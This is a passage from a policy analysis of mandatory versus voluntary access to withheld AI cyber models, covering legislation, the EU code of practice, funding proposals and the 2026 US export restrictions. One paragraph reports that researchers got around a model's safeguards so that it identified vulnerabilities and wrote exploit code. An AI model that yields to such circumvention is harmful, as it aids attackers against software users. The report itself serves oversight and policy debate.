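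The section also sets no deadline for the provider. Stenberg waited weeks after signing Anthropic's contract, and a similar delay would not clearly break the rule. The word "reasonable" is vague too. Identity checks and usage logs would presumably pass, but a limit of one scan a year would probably be disputed. CISA could settle these points in the necessary regulations, which it must issue within 90 days of enactment. The draft's non-exhaustive list of topics for those regulations includes applications, eligibility, the designation of critical packages, and grants, but not access or controls.

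The section does not mention price. A provider could charge its normal rates, and nothing in the text expressly stops it from charging more.

Enforcement is also weak. Section 311 has no penalty clause and gives a maintainer who is refused no express right to sue. The draft's fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to breaches of its transparency and audit rules. The director of CAISI could order an extra audit to verify compliance with the whole Act, which might reveal that a company was refusing eligible maintainers. The draft's whistleblower protection would probably cover an employee who reported the refusals. Neither provision punishes refusal. A provider that valued its relationship with CISA would have reason to comply, but one determined to refuse would risk little beyond its reputation.

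The duty would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. CISA would have 180 days to set up a programme telling maintainers about their new rights, so many might have only two and a half years to use them. A short trial makes sense for an untested rule if it produces evidence. But the draft calls for reports only from maintainers who receive grants. It does not require anyone to record how many maintainers asked for model access, how long they waited or what they found, which Congress would need to know to decide on renewal.

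### The argument for a duty

Neither the draft nor Trahan's summary gives reasons for section 311, but the eligibility rules imply an argument. Only the provider can make the benefits of a withheld model available. The users who need it most are often the least profitable to serve. When they go without, much of the harm falls on third parties, who have no say in the provider's decision. If all of this is true, providers that are merely permitted to supply these users have too little reason to do so.

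Only Anthropic can give a maintainer access to Mythos, but what maintainers need is to have flaws found and fixed, and other tools can do some of that. Hugging Face's responders managed with an open-weight model, and Stenberg saw little sign that Mythos was much better than the tools he already had. The claim that only the provider can help is strongest in the months when one company is well ahead and weakens as competitors catch up.

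Section 311 obliges every covered developer to supply every eligible maintainer. With five such developers and 1,000 maintainers (both invented numbers), it would create up to 5,000 accounts that a criminal might try to steal, although one good model might be enough for most projects. A legislature could instead limit the duty to a model that is clearly better at security work than anything a maintainer could otherwise get. CISA would then have to compare models continually, and developers could dispute each comparison.

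Unpaid maintainers, small hospitals and utilities need access but bring providers little profit. That gives providers a motive to neglect these users, but it does not show that they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both let individual maintainers apply for access and for financial help.

Section 311 therefore protects a group that providers already have some reason to serve and leaves out others with a stronger case. Section 301 of the House draft, on sharing information about cyber threats, singles out one of the omitted groups, small and rural operators of critical infrastructure, which often lack dedicated security staff. The government would have to make sure these operators knew how to send and receive warnings, but no developer would have to give them a model. They may have been left out of section 311 because a hospital, for example, can install a patch but usually can't repair the vendor's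 software, so a model might help it less than it would help the maintainer. But a model could still help hospitals test their networks and investigate intrusions.

The main reason for compelling supply is the benefit to third parties. Suppose a provider spends $5,000 to vet and supply a maintainer who pays $500, and so loses $4,500. If the access prevents an expected $50,000 of damage to people who use the software and adds an expected $10,000 of damage from misuse, society gains $35,000 after the cost of supply. The people who would benefit can't easily pay the provider, because there are millions of them and most have never heard of the software.

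But misuse also harms third parties. If the expected damage from misuse in this example were $60,000 instead of $10,000, supplying the maintainer would leave society $15,000 worse off. An outsider would see the same refusal in both cases. A duty to supply therefore needs someone who can distinguish these cases, and section 311 assigns nobody to do this. CISA would check whether the software was important and whether the maintainer needed help and could use it. The draft does not ask CISA to check how well the maintainer protects an account or how dangerous the model is. The provider could respond to those risks only through its controls.

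So the premises support the conclusion that permission leaves a gap, at least for users who pay little and protect many others. They do not show that a duty is the best way to close it. In the example, a public payment of a little over $4,500 would make it profitable for the provider to supply the maintainer voluntarily. A duty is better when a provider would refuse even if somebody paid, for example because it fears embarrassment or wants to keep its best model for itself, or when it would use its position to demand far more than its costs.

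### Cato's objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the draft does not define access. It approves of voluntary programmes such as Project Glasswing and sees few downsides to them. But if the draft means that companies must provide their services for free, Cato considers it "significant government overreach". It understands why lawmakers want to help maintainers who earn little from their work, but thinks the company that developed a model should decide whether to offer it for free.

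Cato is right about the missing definition. Without one, a maintainer might receive an account that refuses the requests that matter, and a provider might learn only from a later regulation that it owes something costly. The objection about price is weaker because it depends on a requirement that isn't in the text. Congress could answer it by adding that providers may charge their published rates. The grants in the same section could then help maintainers pay, since they can be used for security auditing.

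This would make the duty less intrusive but less useful to anyone without a grant. A monthly $240 scan with Mythos 5.2 would cost a maintainer $2,880 a year, which an unpaid volunteer might well decide not to spend.

Cato would presumably still prefer voluntary programmes if maintainers had to pay, but it does not object to all compulsory access. The draft would also force large developers to open their records and systems to independent auditors. Cato worries about how the government would license those auditors, but it does not call their access overreach, and it expects them to make the system more resistant to government interference. It could defend the distinction by saying that an audit deals with risks the developer creates, while section 311 makes the developer help with flaws in other people's software. That difference is real, but it is less sharp when the developer's own model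 makes those flaws easier for attackers to find.

### What survived in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's next bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act), dated 22 July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop particular people from using a dangerous model. None of its nine sections would require a developer to supply open-source maintainers or any other group of users, or let an official order it to do so.

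The sponsors may not have given up on a duty to supply, even though they left it out. Cato had expected them to split the long draft into several bills, and the FRONTIER Act mainly takes up the draft's first part, on transparency, audits and state law. It also omits the draft's chapters on the workforce and on research. Still, the bill as it stood in July 2026 would not create a duty to supply.

The July version kept the auditors' access and strengthened it in one respect. Under both texts, the auditor may ask for unredacted materials, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs, and the developer must provide them promptly. The June version let the developer impose "access limitations" on the auditor if they were narrowly tailored to protect the developer's secrets. The July version removed that option and allows only security protocols and confidentiality requirements.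 Auditors must report any material limit on what they could see, and a developer that obstructs them risks a fine of up to $1 million a day.

These audits apply to companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The FRONTIER Act requires a simpler annual audit for developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In that audit, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

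If Obernolte and Trahan had written section 311 the same way, a maintainer would have had a right to get access promptly, the provider would have had to justify each control, and refusal would have carried a fine. A duty to supply need not be as weak as section 311, because the same draft contains the language for a stronger one.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from requiring developers to give outside auditors or evaluators access to their models for work on catastrophic risk. It seems to leave room for a state law requiring developers to supply withheld capabilities to defenders, because the areas it would bar states from regulating are risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting.

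### External evaluators under the EU code

The European Union has gone further in giving outsiders access to models for testing. Companies can sign its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the safety and security chapter, signatories promise to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3 cover what evaluators receive, including access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards.

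Section 311 lacks a promise about safeguards, and the code binds only the companies that sign it. A provider may show by other means that it complies with the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers are harder to avoid. From 2 August 2026 it can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by requesting access to a model.

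The European think tank interface proposed a firmer rule in its *Position Statement*. The code would require third-party assessment by default and exempt a provider only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. The think tank also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors so that providers could trust them with sensitive information. The search requirement is a practical answer to the shortage of evaluators, because a provider would have to look for an evaluator before citing the shortage. But the proposal covers only testing, so it would not directly help a hospital or maintainer.

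### Three levels of access for testing

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to define the "appropriate" access that the EU code calls for. They proposed three levels of access, based on what an evaluator can do with the model and what the developer discloses about it. They believe the levels match three standards in the code, though they expect those standards to change.

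| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Standard in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal values and fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as error rates of the safety filters | State of the art | A model with a significant jump in capability |
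| AL3 | White-box: examine and change the model's internal states and control how it learns during fine-tuning | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More innovative methods | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Deeper access helps because asking questions is a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access would need 10,000 attempts on average to see it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is from the probability the model assigns to each word. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

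Deeper access also carries more risk. An evaluator can use those word probabilities to work out parts of the model's design, which a competitor would like to know. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and logging what they do. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often submit to outside testing that no law requires. This is a weak argument for deeper access, because it shows only that companies accept the access they now choose to give, which usually stops well short of AL3.

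Outside evaluators also have limited time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but those who evaluated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

### Why access for testing differs from access for use

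The three levels measure how far an evaluator can see into a model, not how much harm the access could do. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version without refusal training as black-box access, the shallowest level, but warn that a malicious evaluator could use it to carry out a cyberattack. A maintainer who has this access and wants to find and patch flaws would usually gain little from AL2 or AL3. A duty to supply maintainers would therefore spread the access that is most useful to an attacker.

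A duty to supply maintainers also achieves little unless it reaches many of them, whereas a duty to admit evaluators can work with a short list. A few good evaluators can test a model on everybody's behalf, and the twentieth probably adds much less than the second. Maintainers look after different code, so the thousandth may protect software that none of the others has examined. Supplying more recipients means vetting more people and protecting more accounts.

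Controls that suit an evaluator can also make access useless to a maintainer. An evaluator can travel to the developer's office, work there for 20 days and leave with a confidential report. A maintainer has to run the model again whenever the code changes, keep the results and publish the repair. A provider that held maintainers to its rules for evaluators might satisfy a loosely worded duty without helping anyone fix software.

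The case for compulsory testing does not automatically extend to compulsory supply. Testing gives regulators and the public evidence about the provider's own product, and the provider has an interest in limiting what they learn. That is a good reason not to let the provider alone set the terms of testing, even if every evaluator could pay. The case for supplying a software maintainer depends on how much damage the access would prevent, which varies from one package to the next.

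Neither kind of duty covers academic safety researchers well. Many need months of grey-box or white-box access to study how models work, rather than to certify one before its release. Section 311 would cover them only if they also maintained critical software. The American audit rules serve licensed or hired auditors, and the EU code serves evaluators who assess specific risks for a provider or regulator. An academic who wants to publish an independent study of a withheld model would still have to ask the company for both permission and access.

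## The case for funding and institutional support instead of a duty

Supporters of public funding think that users who lack access usually lack other things too. A software maintainer with the best model still has to check and fix the flaws it finds. A hospital needs staff who can run the model without disrupting care, and a university scientist needs the university's approval. If these supporters are right, neither permission nor a duty to supply will help much until users also have the money, staff and approval they need.

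### More findings than people can fix

Anthropic's work on open-source software supports this view. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 projects and 629 known patches, about 12%. On 22 May it had listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, about 6%, as quoted by Openwall (2026). The patched share doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these unpatched reports are recent, and some may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check. Many reports also duplicated one another, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), so some maintainers may have read about the same bug twice.

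Anthropic can use Mythos as much as it likes, but it still has a backlog of bugs to report. The security firms it hired had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through that check. Some of the other confirmed findings were already known. Anthropic says many real bugs remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

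By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in the past year, 43 led to a published vulnerability record. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because showing that a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than showing that it can. If each report took three hours to assess (an invented figure), nine a month would take 27 hours and 70 would take 210, which is more than a full-time job even before anyone writes a fix.

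Businesses with their own staff patch vulnerabilities faster than open-source volunteers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The totals don't show how serious the flaws were, so they are a poor basis for comparing the models. But they suggest that paid staff using a generally available model can fix more flaws than volunteers working from a withheld model's findings.

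### Three proposals for turning access into defence

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, accepts that company programmes help defenders but thinks they concentrate too much on handing out models. "Access is only the starting point", write Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They list five shortcomings:

- Many critical defenders lack the expertise and resources to build a model into their daily work, and some are unwilling to experiment.
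- Federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators appear less involved than technology companies. AI developers also can't see the classified intelligence that would show them which systems most need protection.
- The programmes mainly help people discover flaws. Hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and often can't stop them to install a patch.
- The models are expensive. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.
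- A restricted model is a valuable target, and each partner that receives access has to protect it.

The companies have since dealt with part of this. Infrastructure operators can now apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mythos has become cheaper. If the memo's cost figure refers to Mythos Preview, and smaller models have kept their prices, Mythos now costs about eight times as much as a smaller model, down from 25 times. At that ratio, a utility could still run a smaller model about twice a week for the price of one Mythos scan a month. The last shortcoming also weakens the case for spreading access further, as IAPS wants to do.

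Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped propose differential access in 2025, argue in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that companies manage access but do too little to promote it among defenders. They compare restricted release to a Covid lockdown in that it buys time, but warn that "a head start means nothing if squandered". They estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about eight months. They want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute Covid vaccines.

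Under Ee and Kraprayoon's programme, the government would start by deciding whom to help first. It could favour organisations with wide reach, such as cloud companies, or those whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and electricity suppliers. Engineers would then turn general models into tools that work inside a hospital or utility, and get those tools to the organisations that can't install them alone. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this on its own. Security vendors have little reason to build products for small, scattered customers, and training skilled staff takes years even if hospitals raise pay.

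The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, places more emphasis on fixing flaws. According to its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them if defenders keep working at human speed. CSIS wants Congress to pay for this work for open-source software, smaller businesses and local utilities, which lack money, urgency and technical skill. It also wants Congress to require, or at least encourage, organisations to find and patch their flaws. A requirement would put a legal obligation on defenders, whereas section 311 puts one on the provider. Small utilities would then need the funding even more.

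Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the CSIS report. Google sells AI models and would gain if public money paid for AI defences, though Anthropic's figures also show that more repair work is needed. The three proposals make a case for doing more than granting access. None of them discusses a duty like section 311's or claims that compulsion would be wrong.

### The authorization gap in academic research

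Universities have a different bottleneck, because a researcher who receives access may not yet be free to use it. In *After the Award* (2026), the chemist Olga Lavinda looked for this authorization gap in the published terms of researcher access programmes and in her own attempt to get a university's approval.

She began with 15 access pathways, whose pages she captured on 19 September 2026. To be included, a pathway had to offer frontier models or AI computing, name academic or nonprofit researchers as recipients, publish its terms, and still accept applications or have another round to come. Of the ten that qualified, AI companies ran six, a public agency ran one, and universities or academic consortia ran three.

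Lavinda expected to find many hidden prerequisites, steps that only the researcher's institution could complete and that the eligibility rules did not mention. Two model-assisted passes coded the ten programmes from the same instructions, without access to each other's results. Each found only three hidden prerequisites in total, so her first hypothesis failed. Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. The omissions mostly concerned what happens after an award.

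| What the terms left out | First pass | Second pass | Agreement between passes (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.000 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.492 |
| Who is liable for use and added participants | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.355 |
| A clear path from award to use without further institutional action | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.275 |

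Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On the path from award to use, the codes from the passes matched for five of the ten programmes, compared with about three expected by chance. The totals of eight and nine therefore make the coding look more consistent than it was.

These totals also combine definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones. The first pass found one definite mismatch between what a programme awarded and what the researcher could use, in Anthropic's Claude Team Plan for Scientists, and the second found none. The published terms rarely settle whether a researcher can begin work alone, so the totals do not establish that eight or nine programmes leave researchers stuck.

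In the case study, a provider had awarded a 25-seat workspace to a scientific team at an unnamed US university. Under university policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. Lavinda, who led the team and administered the workspace, asked whether supervised students could use it with public or unrestricted scientific data, and what approval that would need. The system created a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had sent a substantive answer, asked for documents or made a decision. The university had still not replied when she published.

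This case shows that a researcher can follow the published policy and still not get a decision, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the university refused, or whether anyone was working on the request. Lavinda chose this one case and took part in it. The date of the request comes from her own account, and she withholds the original documents to protect the university's identity.

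The programme comparison also has limits. It relies on public documents, which may differ from what providers and universities do in practice, and two model-assisted passes may share mistakes. It mostly covers ordinary seats, credits and computing, and only one of the ten programmes, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, clearly gives researchers a withheld capability. That program's standard term is 365 days, and its term for high-risk access is about 182 days. If the term runs while the researcher waits for clearance, an 18-day delay uses up about a tenth of the high-risk term.

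Lavinda proposes inexpensive remedies. Programmes would record how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, whether the institution has cleared the work, and whether the work continues after a fixed period such as 90 days. They would also state who is accountable for added users. Universities would publish who decides, what evidence they need, which data researchers may use, how long an answer should take and how to appeal. The University of Maryland already publishes its routes for obtaining Claude, and other universities could do the same without waiting for Congress to act or the provider to change anything.

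### Paying maintainers

Much of the existing money for maintainers comes from companies. In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others gave $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, managed by two Linux Foundation initiatives (Linux Foundation, 2026). Split equally among the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard, the grants would come to about $18,000 each, too little to employ a developer for long. A separate GitHub fund has supported 67 projects used in AI software, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026).

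A grant can do more if it pays for someone many projects can share. The PHP Foundation (2026), which supports a programming language used by much of the web, obtained funding for one full-time security engineer for six months. The engineer acts as a trusted intermediary between the people who find flaws and the maintainers who must fix them. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes the start of the work, which included arranging model access and budgets for scanning for the whole group. The team spoke to 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of potential vulnerabilities. Under this arrangement, maintainers don't each have to apply to a provider, but they have more reports to deal with.

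Six months is also short. In October, Quintin (2026) wrote in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that a large share of websites had gone down that week in a crisis involving PHP. Quintin, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blames the crisis on PHP having only a few maintainers, who volunteer in their free time. He wants corporations to contribute both money and people. The crisis came about five months after the grant was announced, so one engineer had evidently not solved the problem, though nobody can tell how much worse it would have been without one.

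Alpha-Omega, one of the initiatives managing the Linux Foundation grants, argues for paying maintainers: "When you pay someone, it becomes their responsibility." When curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for July 2026 to give its team a rest, it still promised to handle emergencies for customers with support contracts. A public grant could buy the same commitment for all users.

### Intermediaries and sector bodies

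Someone else can also check findings before they reach the maintainer. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Microsoft's scanning system, MDASH, examined six open-source projects. *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, gives the figures. The system flagged 9,791 potential problems. After removing duplicates, sorting the rest automatically and having specialists check them, the companies sent maintainers 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55.

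That is 56% of the reports, compared with about 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. Six projects are a small sample, and their maintainers may have had more time or easier bugs. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that checked reports with proposed fixes are worth paying for. The maintainers benefited without needing their own access to a withheld model.

Shared service providers would do similar work for hospitals and utilities. A managed security company, which runs defences for its clients, could hold one approval and protect many of them. If it served, say, 200 small utilities, the AI provider would vet one company instead of 200, and the utilities would not each need a specialist. But an intruder who took over the company's account might learn the weaknesses of all 200. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also warn that service providers may struggle to make the work affordable if the models remain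 expensive.

Sector bodies could adapt tools to equipment that general security companies don't know well. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, is putting more than $40 million into UPGRADE, a programme to build tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff all work on it. One team is building digital copies of hospital systems so that engineers can test a patch without risking patients. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar programmes for water utilities, ports and power grids. They also propose paying engineers to work on site with operators, and having the government promise to buy tools that meet set standards so that companies have a reason to develop them.

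For open-source projects, CSIS suggests a nonprofit that would pool expertise and provide ongoing funding while leaving maintainers independent. It acknowledges that the strongest results from AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. Funding these bodies would therefore mean paying for development as well as for products that already work.

### Public computing and cheaper models

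Academics also need computing power. According to the US National Science Foundation's website, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot allocates computing to researchers. With enough computing power, a researcher can run an open-weight model, fine-tune it and examine its internals without asking an AI company. CSIS recommends government or outside funding for academics' computing so that more independent experts can study advanced models after release.

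Public ownership does not by itself close the authorization gap. NAIRR is the only public-agency pathway in Lavinda's study, and its terms left the same gaps as those of many company programmes. Neither coding pass found a stated duration or a statement of who is liable, and both recorded the path from award to use as unclear.

IAPS wants the government to seek access to cheaper cyber-capable models as well as the leading ones. Developers could train them for tasks that favour defence, such as writing patches, sorting alerts and listing the equipment on a network. IAPS's earlier memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, proposes offering grants, training and technical assistance, and giving defensive researchers priority access to public test facilities.

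Some of the tools already exist. According to Microsoft, all seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, released their systems for finding and patching flaws as open source. Microsoft claims that the software around the models matters more than any single model. InfoQ (2026) reports that MDASH scored 88.45% on a public test of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, about five points above the next entry. That score doesn't prove the claim, because good software may still need a strong model. If the claim is right, a public programme could help many defenders without obtaining the most restricted models for them.

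### When nobody can act on the findings

A duty to supply helps least when a project already knows of more flaws than it can fix. Suppose a maintainer can fix five flaws a month and existing tools find 20. Access to a better model raises the number found to 40, but the maintainer still fixes five. Paying a second developer with the same capacity would raise the number fixed to ten.

The better model might still help by finding flaws that are more dangerous, so that the five repairs prevent more harm, or by drafting patches or sorting incoming reports. Withholding the model from maintainers also does not stop outsiders from sending them reports. The argument for support is therefore strongest when a person has to understand and test each change, and it weakens as models do more of the repair themselves.

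A maintainer's patch protects users only after they install it. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes a report by IBM and Red Hat, which sell software and services to businesses. The report cites a study in which half of the known flaws in third-party software components remained unfixed after 358 days. A law that gave every maintainer access to Mythos would not shorten this delay. A duty on the provider also would not require a university or hospital to approve the tool.

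### When the provider still says no

Funding helps an applicant who has been refused access only if it removes the reason for the refusal. A grant could pay for the security controls that a small utility lacks, but it would not persuade a provider that fears an embarrassing finding to give an evaluator a model without safeguards. Public computing cannot help an academic study the internals of Mythos either, because Anthropic holds the model and would have to agree.

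Intermediaries also need the provider's consent, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict work for clients. If a provider refuses a managed security company, all the clients that relied on that company for access lose it too. CSIS's most ambitious research proposal also depends on access that funding alone can't secure. CSIS proposes that Congress fund an organisation that can examine the training data and internal workings of leading models. The money would pay for analysts, but developers would have to open their systems voluntarily or under a law.

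Sometimes the government itself forbids access, and then neither a grant nor a duty on Anthropic would get it for a hospital. Axios' *Scoop* describes a letter from 32 House members of both parties to the National Cyber Director, which cites reports that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. The members asked for both more defensive access and federal help with checking and patching flaws, so they did not treat the two as alternatives.

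Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would have the White House negotiate agreements with AI developers for continued access to current and future models. The agreements would cover federal agencies, contractors and priority users outside government, including critical infrastructure operators. A large customer can get terms that a single hospital can't, and a developer that wants government business has a reason to agree without being compelled. But the officials negotiating for priority users would also have to decide which users qualify.

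## The case for government control over who gets access

Supporters of government control think the government should decide who receives AI capabilities that could endanger national security, and that everyone else should wait until the government is satisfied. The Trump administration tried a version of this in the summer of 2026. Within six weeks it ordered a voluntary review of new models, barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model, and then lifted the restrictions.

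### The argument in official documents

The case is spread across several official documents. In a one-page summary of the president's June order, the House Republican Policy Committee warns of models that can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. If that is right, giving someone access differs from an ordinary software sale because it lets them do the work of a team of hackers.

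The state also has information that a provider lacks. Intelligence agencies may know about an applicant's ties to a hostile government that a company might miss when it checks identity and purpose. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company.

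Delay is also easier to reverse than release. If officials hold back a harmless model for a month, defenders lose a month of using it, but if a hostile intelligence service has a dangerous model for a day, cutting off its access won't erase its knowledge of the flaws it found.

Some people outside government agree that developers should not have the final say. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers and admit only vetted organisations to the highest. Even Anthropic accepts, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a transparent process set out in law.

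Officials who have intelligence against a particular applicant have good reason to refuse that applicant, but not to make a rural hospital that nobody suspects wait to be chosen. To justify a list of approved users, they would have to show that the capability is so dangerous that even ordinary, well-meaning users should go without it until somebody has checked them.

### The executive order of 2 June

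The order President Trump signed on 2 June was milder than this argument. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports that a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

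The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public waits longer. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another 30 days (a hypothetical figure), general users would wait 60 days. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that the leading models are eight months ahead of open-weight ones, so the wait would use up about a quarter of that lead. The partners could spend part of the 60 days fixing software that everyone relies on, but other defenders would be without the model the whole time.

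Trump also told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These are the high-need users whom providers have the least reason to serve. But the instruction applies to CISA, not to providers, and the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It also provides that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing.

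### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June it received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

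The directive still permitted Americans to use both models, but American customers lost their supply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers that evening.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

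### Two groups of approved users

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained under the original restrictions, although it was the version with stronger safeguards.

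Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which organisations these would be. A list of about 100 organisations also left out nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of users that Anthropic thinks will need such tools.

On the same day, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 20 customers. Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the launch at the government's request and shared the participants' names with the government. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes the customers as approved by the administration, and The Next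 Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer. Officials may only have known who the users were, going by OpenAI's wording, but the other accounts suggest they could reject customers.

### General release

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW reported that Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

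Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint testing. This gave officials a better view of future models, whatever the merits of the ban. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

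Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 more slowly than to Fable. When the controls ended, it had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other Glasswing partners. The table compares who was free to use each model with who could actually use it.

| Date in 2026 | Permission from the US government | Supply by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
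| 9 June | No special restriction | Fable to the public; Mythos to a few partners |
| 12 June | Americans only | No customers |
| 26 June | Americans; for Mythos, also foreign staff of listed organisations and of Anthropic | Mythos to listed organisations, once Anthropic had set up their access |
| 30 June | No special restriction | Mythos to the approved US organisations |
| 1 July | No special restriction | Fable to the public worldwide; Mythos still limited |

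The government withdrew permission with a single letter in one evening. It could not compel supply in the same way, because lifting a ban only allows a company to serve customers. Anthropic wanted these customers back and worked quickly to restore their access. A provider that found a listed utility too costly to serve could have left it without an account, and nothing in the quoted text of Lutnick's letter would have prevented that.

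The slower return of Mythos also shows that a government can limit access without a formal ban. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model may consult officials about customers it is already free to serve.

### The framework and the trusted partner list

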